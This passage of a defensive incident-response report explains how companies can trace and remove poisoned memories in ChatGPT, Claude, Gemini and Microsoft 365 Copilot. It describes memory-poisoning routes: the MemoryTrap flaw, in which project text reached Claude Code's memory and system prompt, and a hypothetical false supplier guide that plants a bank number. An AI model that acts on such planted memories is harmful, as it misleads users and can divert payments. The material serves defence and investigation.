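Filtering an agent's searches or keeping a provenance graph requires control over the software that runs the memory. A company that buys a finished assistant doesn't have this control, so after an incident it depends on the vendor's settings and logs. In ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, deleting a known false memory is usually easy, but it is much harder to find every memory that came from one bad file or to restore memory to an earlier state.

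### Deleting a chat

If Alice deletes the chat in which she gave her door code, most of these assistants may still retain the code. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so she has to delete both. She also has to check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to mention the code. If she turns memory off and back on, ChatGPT may recreate the memory from chats still in her history.

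Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's chats, and deleting a chat removed its content from the summary within 24 hours. The current version saves separate topics while the user is chatting, and these remain after the chat expires or the user deletes it, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Separate topics are easier to correct because users can open one and change or delete it. But companies can no longer rely on the automatic expiry of old chats to clear old memories.

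Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* advises users to delete a chat if they don't want Gemini to use it for personalisation. Instructions that users save separately remain until they delete them. With a work or school account, an administrator controls the stored activity and users can't delete chats, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*.

Copilot has two kinds of memory, and deleting a chat affects them differently. Microsoft tells administrators that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, even if the original chat is gone. Details that Copilot has inferred from chat history disappear only after the user has deleted every chat that contained the information, and this can take up to seven days. A company's retention rules don't apply to either kind. If a company deletes Copilot chats after three months, the saved memories from those chats remain.

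Copies of deleted chats also remain for a while. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* both give 30 days as the normal limit for removing them from company systems. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. These copies matter for privacy, but they shouldn't bring a false memory back into an answer. An unnoticed false memory is more dangerous, and it can last a long time. Gemini, for example, automatically deletes old chats only after 18 months by default.

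The table compares the four assistants. "Not documented" means that these companies' articles on memory and retention mention no such control.

| Question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini, personal account | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting a chat delete the memory made from it? | Not a saved memory | No | Gemini stops using that chat, but saved instructions stay | Not a saved memory; inferred details go within 7 days of deleting every related chat |
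| How long do copies remain? | Deleted chats and logs of deleted memories: up to 30 days | Deleted chats: up to 30 days | Chats read by reviewers: up to 3 years | Inferred details: 30 days after someone turns the feature off |
| Can a user restore an earlier state? | Not deleted chats; some plans have a version history for saved memories | Not after a reset, except from the user's own export | Not documented | Versions planned for September 2026, for investigations |
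| Is there a log of what an answer used? | A list of sources under some answers, possibly incomplete | Links to past chats | Not documented | Audit entries list files and e-mails |
| Is there a log of changes to memory? | Version history on some plans | Not for members' own edits | Not documented | Yes, according to Microsoft in June 2026 |

### Files and copies elsewhere

ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat that used it, so deleting the chat leaves the file in the user's library. It keeps files uploaded to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, until someone deletes that GPT. When a company requests a deleted library file through OpenAI's compliance interface, it may get the error "File not found in workspace". But OpenAI may keep the file in backups for up to 30 more days, so the error doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

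As with the travel policy, developers who use OpenAI's or Google's platform also have to check the uploaded file and its searchable chunks separately.

Connected apps add further copies. Disconnecting an app from Gemini, or deleting something in that app, doesn't delete what Gemini has stored in its activity record. Google warns that after a user deletes an e-mail from Gmail, Gemini's answers may not change for days. Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for the user, keeps working files and code on a remote computer, and the user has to clear these in Spark's settings.

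A false memory can move from one company's assistant to another's. Claude lets users export their memory, and Gemini can import memories and chats from other assistants. If Alice imports a poisoned memory from Claude into Gemini, cleaning up Claude afterwards won't affect the copy in Gemini. Searching Gemini's record for the original hotel guide may also find nothing, because the guide was never there.

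### Getting an earlier memory back

Claude users can stop using memory by pausing or resetting it. Pausing keeps existing memories, while resetting permanently deletes all of them, including those that belong to projects. Users who exported their memories before a false entry appeared can paste them back in as a crude form of rollback, though Anthropic calls importing and exporting experimental.

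ChatGPT's version history might help in a similar way, but OpenAI mentions it only in a list of controls that vary by plan and doesn't say whether users can restore an old version. Neither users nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat.

Microsoft's advice for removing what Copilot has inferred about a user is to switch off personalisation from chat history. If the user switches it back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted memories. This helps if the user switched it off by mistake, but it is dangerous after an attack because the restored memories may include poisoned ones.

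In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed version support for Copilot memory as "in development", with release planned for September. The feature is meant to preserve old versions so that administrators can investigate how a memory changed. Microsoft doesn't mention restoring old versions, so the feature would help with tracing changes more than with recovery.

### What the logs record

Copilot has the most detailed logs of the four. When someone uses it, Microsoft's compliance service, Purview, records the user, the time and the files, e-mails or other content that Copilot accessed. By default, Purview keeps these entries for 180 days. They don't include the text of the prompt or the answer, which an investigator has to retrieve with eDiscovery, a separate search tool.

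Microsoft has published conflicting statements about whether it logs changes to memory. In May 2026, it was still telling administrators that memory actions created no audit entries in Purview. In June, its *Guarding AI memory* (2026) said that Copilot records memory updates in audit logs, where security analysts can find them in a field called "MemoryUpdated". The later article is more likely to be right, but an administrator should check before an incident by saving a harmless memory and looking for the event in the log.

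The log is especially important because the memory itself may not survive. A legal hold, which normally stops anyone from destroying evidence, doesn't preserve Copilot memories, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026). An employee who notices a strange memory and deletes it may therefore destroy the best evidence of the attack.

Claude offers a company much less. It logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not when members edit their own memories. Owners can't view a member's memories in the settings, although the organisation's data exports include them. An owner could compare two exports to see what changed, but not what caused the change.

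### What official guidance asks for

Security organisations now treat memory poisoning as a separate kind of attack. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list for AI agents that it developed with more than 100 experts. The sixth entry, ASI06, covers memory and context poisoning (OWASP, 2025).

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, describes a real example. Cisco researchers found a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. If a developer copied a software project and accepted the agent's suggestion to install the packages the project needed, malicious text from the project could reach the agent's memory and its global hooks, which are commands that run automatically. Through the memory, the text also reached the system prompt. It could influence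 work on other projects, even after the developer restarted the computer.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which closed the route that gave false memories so much authority. Cleaning an already infected computer would also require checking the memory files, hooks and local configuration, because deleting the copied project would leave all three in place.

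*OWASP ASI06*, from the software vendor Vectorize, lists three recovery steps: audit the memory, purge the bad entries and roll back to a snapshot. It contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, where ending the session is enough. The steps are sensible, but rolling back requires a snapshot that an administrator can restore, and none of the four assistants has a documented one for a whole organisation.

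MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes between attacks that plant something in an agent's memory and those that plant it in a single conversation thread. Starting a new chat normally escapes a poisoned thread but not a poisoned memory. The distinction is less useful for assistants that search past chats, because they can bring text from the old thread into a new one.

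ATLAS's memory hardening countermeasure is mostly about prevention. According to a copy in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, its strategies include requiring outside approval before an agent changes its memory and checking retrieved memories before the agent acts on them. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, links attacks to countermeasures through the digital objects they affect, but MITRE's *Memory* shows that nobody has yet defined such objects for memory poisoning.

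*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that a system no longer needs, to protect private data and stop the reuse of dangerous queries. A smaller memory would also give investigators less to search after an attack.

Microsoft's design principles set the most demanding standard for logs, under which security teams should be able to see what changed in a memory, when, why and from where, and who tried to access it. Microsoft also wants to trace each memory back to the content Copilot read and forward to the answers it influenced, but describes this as a goal. An investigation shows that current controls are far from meeting it.

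### A poisoned supplier file

Suppose that on 2 November, Alice receives a payment guide that appears to come from one of her company's suppliers but contains a false bank account number. She saves it to a shared folder and asks Copilot to summarise it, and Copilot saves the account number as a memory. The company's purchasing assistant, built on OpenAI's developer platform, indexes the same folder.

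On 16 November, Alice asks Copilot where to pay an invoice and gets the false number. On 23 November, three weeks after the upload, the supplier asks why it hasn't received the money. Microsoft screens memories for injected instructions before Copilot saves them, but the screening might well have missed a false statement that contained no instructions.

The company can do some of the necessary work with documented controls:

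| Step | Possible with documented controls? |
|---|---|
| Stop Copilot from using saved memories | Yes, but only for all memories at once |
| Find the chats in which Copilot opened the guide | Yes |
| Find every memory that came from the guide | **No**, staff have to search by time and wording |
| Withdraw one memory without deleting it | **No** |
| Delete the guide from the purchasing assistant | Yes |
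| Delete the false memories | Yes, once someone has found them |
| Return Copilot's memory to 1 November | **No** |
| Rebuild later memories without the guide | **No** |
| Check that the false number is gone | **No** built-in test, staff have to do this themselves |

#### Stopping the damage

Before changing any settings, the administrator should export the Copilot memories of everyone who might have used the guide, because a legal hold won't preserve those memories. Copilot keeps memories in a hidden folder in each employee's mailbox, as entries that look like contact cards. A search for them also returns the employee's ordinary contacts.

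The administrator can then turn off the enhanced personalization setting. Copilot stops applying saved memories but doesn't delete them. The administrator can't block just one kind of information, so every employee in the affected group goes without memory during the investigation. Turning the setting off also schedules details inferred from chat history for deletion after 30 days, which is another reason to export first.

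On Claude, the equivalent step would be a serious mistake, because when an owner turns memory off for the organisation, Claude immediately deletes every member's memories. The company would lose the good ones along with the evidence. It would be better to ask the affected members to pause memory themselves.

The purchasing assistant needs its own emergency measures. Staff have to move the guide out of the shared folder, keeping a copy as evidence, and pause the job that adds new files to the index.

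#### Tracing the guide

The audit log goes back 180 days by default, so it covers the three weeks. A search for the guide might return 14 conversations by nine employees. The investigator can fetch the text of those conversations through eDiscovery, and can include anything said in the same Copilot conversation within 12 hours of each match. This helps because Alice may not have named the supplier in every question.

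The investigator next has to find the memories. Suppose the log shows five memory updates among the same nine employees within minutes of those conversations. The timing makes the guide a likely source, but Copilot may have saved something unrelated, such as a preference for short answers. The investigator has to read the memories to find out.

Checking only those nine employees could also miss later copies. On 16 November, Copilot may have answered from memory without opening the guide, so the log entry for that conversation might not mention the file. If Copilot then saved a new memory from its own answer, nothing in the documented log would connect that memory to the guide. The investigator should therefore search every mailbox for the false account number and the supplier's name. This search could still miss a memory that contains neither, such as "the supplier changed banks in November".

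Microsoft's researchers found pre-filled links on company websites that plant memories without using a file, so a search by file name would not find those memories.

#### Withdrawing and deleting

Ideally, the administrator would mark the guide and everything made from it as invalid, and the assistants would ignore all of it during the investigation. The purchasing assistant nearly allows this, because staff can remove the guide from its vector store and keep the uploaded file. Copilot has no documented way to disable a single memory without deleting it, so the administrator has to delete the original and rely on the exported copy as evidence.

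An administrator can delete Copilot memories through Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for working directly with a company's stored data. This doesn't delete custom instructions, which employees write themselves, so each employee has to check whether they have copied the false number into theirs.

Employees should also delete every chat that contains the number. Switching off personalisation from chat history, as Microsoft suggests, isn't enough on its own, because the false number could return from the old chats if the company switched personalisation off on 23 November and back on two weeks later. A retention policy can preserve copies of the prompts and answers for investigators after the chats are deleted from employees' accounts.

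The false number may also have reached ordinary documents. davidrobbins lists several that Copilot and its meeting assistant can create:

- **Copilot Pages**, which are editable documents stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.
- **Meeting notes**, stored in the OneDrive folder of the person who started the meeting assistant.
- **Tasks**, stored in the mailbox of the person who has to do them.

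A search of Alice's mailbox would not find any of the Pages or meeting notes. If the company misses one of these documents, Copilot could read the false number there and save it again.

For the purchasing assistant, OpenAI's command for deleting a file also removes that file from every vector store. Any leftover vectors would matter little here because the guide contains no private data.

#### Rebuilding

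Copilot has no documented way to restore its memory to its 1 November state, or to rerun the later memory-writing steps without the guide, as selective replay does. If a false memory also contained something useful, such as the name of the supplier's new contact, someone has to re-enter that fact by hand.

Staff should get the correct account number from the supplier through a contact they already trust, then put a corrected guide in the shared folder. Otherwise, the old guide could leave a gap that another false document might fill. These steps don't recover the payment, which the company has to take up with its bank.

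#### Testing again

To check whether the false number is still saved, the tester needs to ask Copilot the question from 16 November again in an ordinary chat with personalisation switched on. Temporary chats don't use memory, so the number wouldn't appear in the answer even if it were still saved. Afterwards, the tester has to delete the test chat and any memory it created.

ChatGPT is better suited to this kind of test. Its temporary chats can use existing memories without creating or changing any, if the tester chooses this before starting. A wrong answer in the test then won't become a new memory.

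Some controls take time to work, so one test isn't enough. After employees delete the relevant chats, Copilot can take up to seven days to remove the inferred details. The company could test on the day of the clean-up, again after eight days, and again a few weeks after personalisation is back in normal use. Each time, the tester should also question the purchasing assistant and search the mailboxes for the false number.

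It would help to ask the same questions from an account that never had access to the guide. If the number is wrong in both accounts, the cause is probably a source they share, such as a leftover meeting note, and the company should search its documents again before looking for more memories.
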